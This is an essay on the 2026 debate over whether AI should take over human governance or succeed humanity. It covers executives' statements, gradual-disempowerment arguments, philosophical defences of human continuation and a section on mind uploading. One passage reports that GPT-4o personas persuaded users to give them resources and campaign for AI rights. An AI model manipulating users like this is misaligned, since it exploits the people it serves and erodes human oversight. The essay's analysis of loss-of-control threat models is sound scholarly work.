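In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue in public about whether their own industry had accepted the loss of human control. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, from June, quotes Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI. He described the choice between Anthropic and OpenAI as one between a "loving ensouled machine God" that watches over humanity and a humanity entrusted with the tools of its own progress. He was particularly worried about the constitution Anthropic wrote for its AI model, Claude, because he thought its agreeable language about ethics might give Claude a mandate to decide who gets power.

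In a Harvard lecture that he adapted for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people could even with AI's help. Human managers would only slow the company down, so they would have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happened throughout the economy, markets might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, without any machine having rebelled or any owner having wanted to lose power.

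Ball's "silent consensus" is the belief, seldom stated openly, that humans are bound to lose their "primacy over world affairs", or that a robust alternative is hard to picture. Someone can hold this belief and hate the prospect. Ball rejects it because he sees civilisation as an inheritance that belongs to humans. He was speaking for himself, but his employer competes with Anthropic, and the dispute soon became hard to separate from that rivalry.

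By August, Altman had told an interviewer that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (TechRadar, *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*). On 2 November he said in Abu Dhabi that there "should not be a handoff to AI", and that he could not believe this set OpenAI apart from other AI companies, "but it does" (The National, *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman*, 2026). In a post that week, he wrote that the need to keep control "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). OpenAI would then have to hold back a more capable system if people could not stay in charge of it. Business Today reports that he and Brockman also want companies to take into account competitive pressure and both accidental and intentional transfers of control.

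Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely, and he thought the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

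Wang did not describe another path. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. In a second post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang replied that Meta had delayed Muse's launch by months for safety reasons. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted all AI companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people rather than on having AI improve itself. But serving people can also mean taking over their decisions. Klein's everyday example of gradual loss is Muse, which can answer messages and make bookings for users who give it access to their email, calendars and bank accounts.

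### Amodei's denial

On 25 November Axios, citing anonymous sources, reported that many people inside Anthropic expected and favoured a transfer of some power to AI. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, the story described a consensus among some employees associated with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. A follow-up by Axios, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), cites a company slide from several years ago that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

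Zvi Mowshowitz, of the newsletter thezvi, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company fully approved it. He also notes that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the silent consensus. The slide and the anonymous accounts make it likely that some people at Anthropic have thought this way. They are much weaker evidence of how many still do or what the company plans.

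Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. "I think turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea," he wrote. He pointed out that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

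He held a more mixed view of automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought this could save many lives, but he might want limits where AI builds the next generation of AI or where jobs disappear too quickly for people to adapt. He also accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated slogans about human agency while selling products that automated just as much.

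Amodei's denial is unambiguous, and thezvi confirms that it matches his earlier public statements. But gradual disempowerment would blur his distinction between governing and doing tasks. Suppose a tax office lets software assess returns, then choose whom to investigate, and then draft the rules. It has automated three tasks without anyone voting to let software govern. What Amodei complains about in his rivals makes the problem worse, because if all the companies sell similar automation, an executive's sincere opposition to a handover may do little to prevent one.

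An OpenAI employee who posts as roon came close to admitting this. In a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, roon wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that betting on machines had been the best predictor of success for decades. Organisations, roon added, ended up giving more of themselves to the machines whatever their original goal. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have no workable alternative to a handover. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence.

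Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted for companies to build such systems. It argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build them, whereas Amodei's proposals mostly concern what happens afterwards. This criticism applies equally to Altman and Wang.

### Whether owners and voters would keep control

AI systems own no shares and cast no votes. Shareholders can dismiss a board and voters can dismiss a government, so people could in principle take back any power they regretted giving away. They have reversed large delegations of power before, as when Britain left the European Union 47 years after joining its predecessor.

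AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that people and organisations will stay in control and that directing AI will make up a growing part of human work. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades, because people adopt inventions much more slowly than researchers produce them. That would leave time to notice and correct mistakes.

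Britain could leave the European Union because it still had its own ministries and courts, and people who knew how to run them. A company that had relied on software for its purchasing for a generation might have nobody able to take over. Kulveit and colleagues also consider owning capital a weak defence. Owners who could not follow what their companies were doing would have little control over them, and those who insisted on human judgement would probably earn less than those who did not.

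People may also defer to a machine they are free to overrule. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object, though they could have prevented the crash. AI also works so quickly that a person who must approve each decision may have no time to consider it.

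How long people would have to respond depends largely on how much human judgement slows a company down. If it reduced the company's growth by one percentage point a year, competitors without it would take centuries to dominate, as in the example of the single-minded workers. If it meant waiting a month for a decision that a rival's software made in a second, those competitors might dominate within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is most convincing where adoption is slow for legal or practical reasons, as in courts and hospitals. It also assumes AI short of superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually defined. That assumption is harder to rely on now that an AI system has solved 98% of a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, a result that Fakti.bg also reports.

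The few people who owned the most important AI companies could keep control long after everyone else, including voters, had lost it. Ball mentions this possibility too. Some humans would then still be in control, but most people would have no more influence than if machines had taken over.

### Whether humans ever had control

Chin and colleagues mention the argument that humans cannot lose control because they never had it. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and no vote could have stopped it. Ball agrees that there is no "we" who decides where the world goes, but he replies in Hyperdimensional that humans collectively still have primacy, because no other species seriously competes with them for control over resources.

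Control is also a matter of degree. Chin and colleagues argue that it is always held by particular people at a particular level, so people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. A farmer may have no influence over the price of wheat but still decide what to plant.

People can also influence events without controlling them. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's population, the Crown ordered labourers to work for their pre-plague wages. Wages rose anyway over the following decades, because workers were scarce and landowners needed them. The labourers had no vote and no plan for the country, and few could have influenced the king. If machines could have brought in the harvest, the labourers would have had nothing to bargain with.

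## The view that humans should continue even if better minds are possible

If nobody needed their labour, people would have to find some other reason for keeping their place in the world. Several writers have looked for reasons that would hold even if better minds existed, since humans could then no longer claim to be the best. These writers have to answer Shiller, who would let humanity die out to make room for happier artificial minds and finds no good account of what makes humans irreplaceable.

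### Loyalty to one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, concedes that a theory of value in which only biological humans counted would be hard to justify. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her family to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she rejects the same exchange for humanity.

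She would accept humans changing very gradually, if each generation produced the next and approved of it, and she compares this to the evolution of humans from apes. She contrasts it with a world where chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might run it better, but the chimpanzees would have no descendants.

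Page called people with such preferences "specieist", and the implied comparison with racism is a serious objection. Family loyalty usually grows out of years of shared life, which nobody has with eight billion strangers, so in that respect humanity is more like a race than a family. But Panickssery asks only that humans not disappear. Parents may feed their own child first, but not by stealing another child's food. Within that limit, loyalty lets humans refuse to make way for others, but it does not let them mistreat an artificial mind that can suffer. The refusal also does not depend entirely on loyalty. Most people would think it wrong to sterilise a nation to make room for a happier one, even if they had no connection to either.

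Panickssery also called her preference hardwired. One reader replied that he had a hardwired urge to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. He was right that biology explains the preference without justifying it. A better defence is that most people still approve of loving their families after thinking about it, while few approve of the urge to hurt opponents.

### Looking after a shared past

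Dean Ball, who attacked the "silent consensus" in his Harvard lecture, happily calls himself a human chauvinist. His main argument for human primacy is based on history, not intellect, because he expects machines to make progress on problems that have defeated humans for centuries. Humans worked out ethics and law, composed music and wrote history, and he describes their civilisation as a flame that belongs to the people who tended it.

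Faggella used the same image to argue that AI should carry the flame if it could take it further. He has a point if all that matters is that the flame keeps burning, because a machine might preserve every language and manuscript better than people do. Ball grants that machines that have read nearly the whole written record are heirs in some sense. His best answer is that people look after this inheritance by taking part in it. He borrows the philosopher Michael Oakeshott's phrase "the conversation of mankind", and people would no longer be part of that conversation if machines took their place, even if the machines were better at it.

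Ball also points out that he does not lose his standing as a citizen when his neighbour has better judgement. This argument is not biased towards humans, since it would apply to any citizen. But it supports equal standing, whereas Ball wants humans to have primacy. If AIs were persons, his principle might give each of them a vote, and they could soon outnumber humans.

### Keeping what is already here

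In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a more general bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He was a socialist, and this conservatism has nothing to do with party politics.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Cohen's essay collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* identifies three considerations behind the bias. A thing may have personal value because of its relationship to someone, like a grandmother's teapot. It may also have value as the particular thing it is. And people should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to reshape. If villagers immediately agreed to exchange their medieval church for a slightly more beautiful one, Cohen would say that they had never properly valued the old one.

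Cohen's view is a better answer to the charge of species bias than loyalty is, because if artificial minds had come first and someone proposed replacing them with happier humans, a follower of Cohen would side with the artificial minds.

Samuel Scheffler, whose thought experiments Danaher borrowed, sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. He lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would vanish with humanity. Successors might continue some of these, but those without bodies could not dance, even if they knew everything about dancing.

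*Against Conservatism About Value* replies that people would have Cohen's intuitions even if he were wrong, because they have a general bias towards the status quo. It also distinguishes two versions of his view. In one, replacing a valuable thing is bad only at the moment of replacement, so any improvement that lasted long enough would make up for it. In the other, it stays bad for as long as the original would have lasted, so people today might still have to count every forest that medieval farmers cleared as a loss.

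Cohen's examples may not require a special bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants the most valuable outcome can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. The old church might then be worth more than the prettier one. Sass adds that people may still have stronger reasons to preserve such things than to create new ones. Either explanation could apply to humanity, since no successor, however happy, would have lived through human history.

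Cohen's bias is not absolute, so it matters how much better the successors would be. If humanity is worth 100 and the bias adds 50, successors worth 160 should replace it. Some philosophers think the reachable universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, which would outweigh any plausible bias. But if the successors left Earth to humans, as Moravec expected, the bias would have to outweigh only what they could have gained from one planet. In reply to Panickssery, one reader proposed giving people who want ordinary human lives everything within a billion light years, and leaving the rest to those who want to maximise value. Another objected that ordinary people should not have to risk everything they care about for someone else's small chance of utopia. This objection concerns the danger of building the successors, which dividing up the universe would not remove.

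### What people now alive want

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argues that succession would lack legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, he writes, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity would mainly have to use force or trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later. He allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over control, but thinks this would be very different from losing it to competition that nobody controls.

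The right not to be killed or sterilised rules out a violent takeover, but not Shiller's plan, in which each generation freely chooses to have fewer children. Nobody has a right to make strangers reproduce, so opponents of the plan would have to appeal to their wishes about the future. Surveys give some idea of what those wishes are.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad when asked whether it would be bad or not bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys that also allowed the answers "good" and "neither". In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said that extinction within about a century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. People in one of the American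 samples thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad, which suggests that many people object to more than the suffering.

These results are less informative about succession, because Coleman and colleagues did not mention successors and most participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone. One of the reasons participants endorsed most strongly was that all human progress would be lost, but successors who kept human science and art could prevent much of that loss. Another was the duty to protect future generations, which might or might not include artificial ones.

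*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in 2023, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. The second figure is awkward for successionists, many of whom want a successor to be conscious above all. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

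This opposition is broad, but few people treat it as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their top two issues. None of these surveys asked whether people would accept kind, conscious successors after a peaceful transition, so they cannot separate opposition to succession from fear of a disaster.

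Following the majority's wishes would not protect everyone. In the discussion of Panickssery's essay, one reader suggested that most people might eventually decide that having an unenhanced child was abuse. Panickssery replied that even an AI that did what its makers wanted could seriously threaten people whose values differed from its makers'.

### An end that nobody objects to

Suppose three centuries from now the last few thousand humans are healthy, free and content among artificial friends, and they all decide not to have children. Nobody violates their rights or frustrates their wishes. Panickssery's objection would no longer apply, because it depends on a preference that nobody would still have.

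One version of Cohen's argument would no longer apply either. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases conservatism on the attachments people form to the things that make up their lives. Breaking these attachments hurts, which is a reason to favour a thing someone is attached to over one that nobody is. If the last humans were more attached to their artificial friends than to the future of their species, this reason would favour the friends. Torres, who fiercely opposes successionism, might not object either. With some qualifications, Torres holds that extinction is bad only if it causes suffering or cuts lives short.

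Cohen's idea of particular value still applies. A medieval church still has value after the last villager stops caring about it, and humanity might be similar. Ball could add that the last humans would be stewards of something that was not theirs alone. But it is unclear whom they would wrong by letting humanity end. There would be no later generations to object, and people have already gone against many wishes of the dead. For example, most medieval Europeans would have been appalled by how few of their descendants go to church.

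Even a unanimous decision can be mistaken, which is a more practical reason for caution. Kulveit argues that people do not yet understand consciousness or value well enough to know what they would be destroying. This supports keeping humans until someone does understand, though perhaps not forever.

He also warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some personas adopted by ChatGPT's GPT-4o model persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A far more capable system might win everyone's agreement without a good argument.

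### Why succession might appeal to people who build AI

Kulveit also tries to explain why successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true. Most people who build AI know the argument that minds much more capable than ours might escape human control, yet they are helping to create such minds and want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad about becoming obsolete, afraid of a catastrophe and anxious to be on the winning side of history. They have also grown up with the idea that technology usually makes life better. Believing that replacing humanity is heroic or inevitable would relieve all these tensions.

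He thinks people build such beliefs from older ideas and attitudes, such as contempt for human failings, the extension of moral concern to new groups, and Moravec's picture of machines as children. He expects the tension to be greatest among those closest to the work. Chatbots might add to it, since a character that claims to be conscious and forms bonds with its users can spread the idea effectively.

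The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with examples rather than measurements. Researchers could test it by asking engineers about succession before they join an AI company and again a few years later.

Even a successful test would not show that successionism was false. A scientist whose company will go bankrupt unless its new drug works has a strong motive to believe in the drug, but the drug may still work, and a trial is the way to find out. The motive does make the scientist's confidence weaker evidence. If an engineer would be equally likely to believe in succession whether or not it was a good idea, the engineer's belief is no evidence that it is. The applause Faggella received is therefore weak evidence that he is right, but his critics still have to answer his arguments.

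Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous. One commenter said he should have answered its arguments before analysing its supporters, and that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about beliefs in AI doom and had notes for an essay on them. The same kind of analysis applies to people who think humanity should continue. Evolution could have given them a preference for their own kind, and habit a preference for the status quo, whether or not humanity ought to continue.

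### The charge of eugenics

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, judges successionism by its resemblance to twentieth-century eugenics. Torres argues that the earlier eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, whereas today's transhumanists want a new species to take over. Torres uses "digital eugenics" to mean the wish to leave biology behind, either by uploading human minds or by building separate AIs to replace them. The investor Peter Thiel falls outside this definition because he wants to keep his body and transform it. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in 2025 whether the human race should survive, he hesitated conspicuously before saying yes.

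The comparison with eugenics fits people who rank kinds of life and want the lower kind to stop reproducing. Torres quotes Jaron Lanier, who says he has met AI workers who consider it unethical to have human babies. But much of the horror of eugenics came from coercion. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people, whereas Shiller rejects force. Altman, another of Torres's examples, signed up with the company Nectome to preserve his own brain for uploading, which doesn't prevent anyone from having children.

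Torres also includes Yudkowsky, who said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only way to create godlike beings who cared about each other, and if it would reliably work. His answer was conditional, and he campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. The eugenics comparison is more useful as a warning to ask who is ranking the lives and whether anyone can refuse.

In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch made a related accusation against transhumanists. He grouped them with environmental thinkers who would welcome human extinction, because he thought both were working towards a world without humans. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, replies that new forms of life do not have to wipe out old ones. Bacteria found new places to live after more complex cells evolved, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He says that most transhumanists do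 not see human extinction as necessary, unavoidable or desirable, and that they are much closer to ordinary humanists than to people who want humans gone.

Ćirković is right that replacement need not mean extinction, but he chose encouraging examples. Neanderthals, who died out within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, may be a closer parallel because both groups wanted the same land and game. Humans could also survive in great numbers, as bacteria have, and still suffer the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

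Kirsch wanted a third way in which humans would remain roughly as they are. Ćirković considers this unstable because evolution and culture will keep changing people whatever they decide, and he asks whether it would require bans on advanced AI research and space settlement. Panickssery's position avoids most of this problem because she accepts change that each generation approves, but it would still require people to restrain any AI that might displace them.

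### If the successors were our uploaded selves

Ćirković says that if humans changed into something that kept all their values and knowledge, they would not really have disappeared, but Torres would count the same change as the extinction of our species. How we judge uploading depends heavily on whether the people themselves survive it.

Suppose everyone on Earth freely chose uploading, and no biological humans remained. If each upload were the same person as before, Panickssery's relatives would still be her relatives, so her loyalty to them would be a reason to favour the uploads. She says she might accept this if the uploads were faithful and their lives were as real as ours. Nobody would have lost a friend, and Ball's inheritance would stay with people who remembered it.

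Something valuable might still be lost. When the last speakers of a language raise their children in another one, the language disappears, even though nobody dies and perhaps nobody does wrong. Pregnancy, old age and family meals might disappear in the same way. Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things would be a reason to avoid that loss, but people who understood what they were giving up could reasonably decide that the gains were worth it.

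If the uploads were not the same people, everyone would have died and been replaced by copies. Torres expects this result, because a computer can run two copies of an upload, and one person cannot be in two places at once. Panickssery's family would have been exchanged for other people, and a follower of Cohen would object as he would to replacing the medieval church with a perfect replica. Everyone would have consented, but only because they expected to survive. The uploads would remember consenting and would probably report that the procedure had gone well.

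## Would a person survive the replacement of their brain?

If everyone on Earth chose uploading, they would do so because they expected to wake up afterwards. They would be right only if the upload was conscious and was the same person who went in. Chalmers (2014) treats these as separate questions in *Mind Uploading*. To show that the answers can differ, he imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has exactly the same experiences. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, and the twin's survival would be at most some consolation.

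### Whether the result would be conscious

Functionalists think a simulation of a conscious brain would itself be conscious, just as a simulated computer really does compute. Their opponents compare it to a simulated rainstorm, which is not wet. Nobody knows how silicon could produce experiences, but Chalmers points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either, so this ignorance is no reason to favour neurons.

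His main argument for functionalism concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a headache. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, starts by supposing that functionalism is false, and tries to show that this leads somewhere absurd:

1. Suppose a robot has silicon chips organised exactly like a person's neurons, but has no experiences because it is made of silicon.
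2. Surgeons could then turn the person into the robot one neuron at a time. Each chip takes in the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces and sends out the same ones, so the person goes on behaving exactly as before.
3. The person has experiences at the start and none at the end, so the experiences must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If they vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron for a chip and back again could switch a whole field of experience off and on. No known law of nature contains a jump like that.
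5. If they faded, somebody halfway through would have weak experiences and not know it. At a basketball game, he would praise the bright red and yellow uniforms while seeing pale pink and murky brown, and complain about a noise that was to him only a distant rumble. He would be sane, attentive and wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so the experiences probably stay as they were, and the robot is probably conscious after all.

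The argument applies only to chips that copy neurons closely enough to preserve everything the person can do. If other brain cells contribute to those abilities, chips have to replace them too. If neurons do something that no computer can calculate, such chips are impossible, and the argument doesn't apply to the chips that engineers can actually build. Chalmers accepts this limit, which matters in practice because a patient would want to know how good the copy was before relying on an argument about perfect copies.

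One objection is that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experiences. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind from brain damage, yet insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that such patients no longer reason properly, whereas the man at the basketball game reasons as well as anyone. But Chalmers is assuming that a mind is healthy whenever it is organised like a healthy one. The philosopher Ned Block has objected that this begs the question, since someone who doubts functionalism would say that a man who is wrong about everything he sees has something wrong with him.

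Chalmers has a second argument, which uses a switch much like the button that Moravec gave his patient. Suppose a silicon circuit would make a person see blue where their own neurons make them see red. Surgeons install the circuit as a backup and flip the switch back and forth. An apple on the desk looks red, then blue, then red again to the person, who notices nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, and concludes that a perfect copy would have the same kind of experiences as the original, not just some experiences.

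### Searle's trapped patient

The philosopher John Searle described a more frightening possibility, which Chalmers quotes. As the chips go in, the patient's experience shrinks, and the patient knows it. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Eventually the experience disappears, while the body keeps behaving normally.

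Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could be producing the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, and nobody thinks the chips are producing it. For the patient to think "I'm going blind" while every part of the brain did what it does during a pleasant game of basketball, thoughts would have to be independent of what the brain does. This is a good answer to Searle's version, but it doesn't rule out a patient who loses experiences and never realises it. That case is less dramatic but more worrying, because nobody would even want to complain.

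### Mogensen's vague brain

Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, looks for an alternative to consciousness either disappearing suddenly or fading. He considers the view that consciousness is a pattern of activity in a brain, in the way that water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less clear that the thing in the skull is a brain. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is one, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with some hair left is bald.

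There would then also be no fact about whether the man at the basketball game was having his original, vivid experience, but it would be definite that he was not having a different, fainter one. So he would never be in the position Chalmers finds absurd, of seeing pale pink and calling it bright red.

Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find. On their view, one particular neuron would have to make the difference between a vivid experience and none. Mogensen tries to make this less shocking with an analogy. Someone writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no longer a sentence on the page. An experience might likewise stay fully vivid until nothing is left to sustain it.

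This reply runs into a problem if surgeons replace all the neurons that deal with vision before any others. Someone who ties consciousness to neurons would naturally think that the patient now hears and feels but does not see. But the patient would still claim to see, which is the kind of case Chalmers considers absurd. Mogensen therefore has to assume that activity in any part of the brain is conscious only as part of a pattern that spans the brain, so that sight and hearing would survive or disappear together. He is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries, but he is undecided about this second, holistic assumption, and he claims only to have weakened Chalmers's argument.

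Even so, a patient should find his account troubling. If he is right, the patient could not stop at any percentage of chips and be sure of having kept their experiences. The doctors could not find a safe limit by measuring more carefully, because over part of the range there would be no fact about whether the patient had kept them.

### Why the patient's report proves little

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects to merging with AI because people might lose their consciousness in the process without anyone noticing. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe two reasons for her worry. Carbon can form the complicated molecules that life needs and silicon cannot, so the difference between them might matter to consciousness too. The human brain also does many sophisticated things without consciousness, such as much of driving a familiar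 car, and a silicon brain might do everything that way.

The chemical reason shows only that the two elements differ, not that the difference affects experience. The second reason is better, but a functionalist can reply that the brain organises its unconscious work differently from its conscious work, so a copy that reproduced the organisation would reproduce the difference. Schneider would not accept that chips can copy the brain so exactly, because she thinks silicon will always differ from neurons at a small enough scale. If so, Chalmers's argument does not apply to real implants. If she is right to worry, consciousness might exist only in the biological part of Kurzweil's merged mind, and would end when that part died.

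Schneider proposed the Chip Test to find out. Doctors would suppress one small region of a volunteer's brain and have a chip take over its function, while the volunteer introspects to check whether anything is missing. If nothing is missing, they would move on to the next region. Schneider would trust the report of someone with only one small part replaced, but not a claim to be conscious from someone whose brain was entirely silicon.

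Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that this trust is misplaced. Suppose one region of the brain normally produces the feeling of thirst, and a second region checks the first when the volunteer looks inward. Surgeons replace the first region with a chip that sends out the same signals. The second region receives the same signals as before, so the volunteer sincerely reports feeling thirsty whether or not the chip feels anything. Anyone who doubts the fully silicon person's report should have the same doubt about the partly silicon person's. Replacing the brain gradually doesn't help, since people often slide into a mistake more easily by small steps.

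A little probability theory makes the point exact. Let C mean that the volunteer's experience is unchanged, and R that the volunteer reports no change. Then

P(C given R) / P(not C given R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R given C) / P(R given not C)].

If the chip is a perfect copy, the volunteer gives the same report whether or not silicon can support experience, so the last fraction is 1 and the probability doesn't change. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance that silicon could support experience should still think so after a thousand volunteers say they feel fine. The test would help find imperfect chips, because a chip that sent the wrong signals might well make a volunteer notice a difference.

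The same objection weakens Chalmers's fifth step. He thinks it very unlikely that a sane person could be wrong about so much. That is true of ordinary people, but the chips would be sending the rest of the brain exactly the signals that produce confident reports. Someone who already doubts that silicon can have experiences should therefore expect the mistake rather than find it absurd.

Chalmers predicts that partial replacement would convince most people anyway. Once they had friends and relatives with silicon in their heads who behaved normally, the idea that these people felt nothing would seem as offensive as the same claim about another ethnic group. He is probably right, but this should worry anyone who doubts that replacement preserves consciousness, because public confidence would grow just as fast if it destroyed consciousness. A society could therefore replace the brains of its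 whole population while unanimously and mistakenly believing that everyone was still conscious.

None of this shows that silicon copies would lack experience. As Chalmers points out, nobody has found a relevant difference between neurons and chips that do the same job, which makes functionalism the more plausible view. But it could still be wrong, and asking the patients would not settle the question.

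### Two arguments about Dave

Suppose the upload is conscious. Chalmers uses the example of a man called Dave to give one argument that the upload would be a new person and another that it would still be Dave.

In the first, a machine scans Dave without harming him and runs the scan on a computer. There are now two people, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave has Dave's body, and nearly everyone would say he keeps Dave's house, job and marriage, because he is Dave. DigiDave is then somebody else, even if he has Dave's memories. DigiDave would have been exactly the same if the machine had destroyed Dave's brain during the scan, so it is hard to see how destroying the brain could have made him Dave. It seems that a person whose brain is destroyed in the scan dies.

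In the second argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a perfect silicon copy every month. Replacing 1% doesn't turn him into someone else, so each month he is the same person he was the month before. After 100 months he has no biological brain left, and he is still Dave. Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive it over years, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace everything at once, which is the destructive upload that the first argument counted as death.

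Since the two conclusions contradict each other, at least one of the arguments must contain a mistake. Someone who thinks Dave survives the upload can say that a person continues as whoever is most closely related to them afterwards, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave otherwise. But this view has odd results. Suppose a technician is supposed to destroy the old brain at noon but goes to lunch first and destroys it an hour later. DigiDave is not Dave during that hour, and when BioDave is destroyed, it seems that DigiDave becomes Dave even though nothing has happened to DigiDave.

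Chalmers thinks it better to say that Dave survives as both men. Philosophers have long discussed a similar case in which surgeons put the two halves of one brain into two bodies, and both halves work. Neither resulting person has a better claim to be the original, but it would be strange to say that the original died because there were two successors instead of one. This is difficult to apply to Dave because both men would have a claim to his one house and one marriage.

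Someone who thinks the upload kills Dave has to explain what is wrong with the second argument. One answer is that small steps can add up, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. Dave might survive each month almost completely, but less and less of him would remain. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so by this reasoning we may all be dying slowly already. This reply is weaker than it looks, because living cells take in new material and build it into themselves. A defender of biology can say that this is how a living thing continues, and that a surgeon who installs chips is doing something else.

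Chalmers thinks the better answer is that the intermediate stages matter to whether a person survives. If a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one at a time, most people would call the result the same ship, even if the work took only a few days. If the shipyard builds a duplicate from new planks and burns the original, they would call the duplicate a new ship. Dave might similarly survive gradual replacement but not instant copying. But people can settle what to call a ship by agreement, and Dave is unlikely to think agreement can settle whether he wakes up.

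Chalmers does not claim to have solved the problem. He leans towards thinking that a person would survive a destructive upload, but he would hesitate before having one himself. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and certain that it is the safest way to upload.

### Parfit's spectrums

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thought that the disagreement rests on a mistake about what people are. He imagines a teletransporter that destroys his body on Earth while recording every cell, then sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. Some people think this is a fast way to travel, and others think it is a way to die. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Among those who thought that a person continues through their memories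 and other psychological connections, 67% said survival and 22% death. Among those with a biological view of what a person is, 12% said survival and 70% death.

To find out what these beliefs involve, Parfit considers ranges of cases that he calls spectrums:

- In the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace some proportion of his cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. At one end they replace none, and at the other end they replace all of them, as the teletransporter does.
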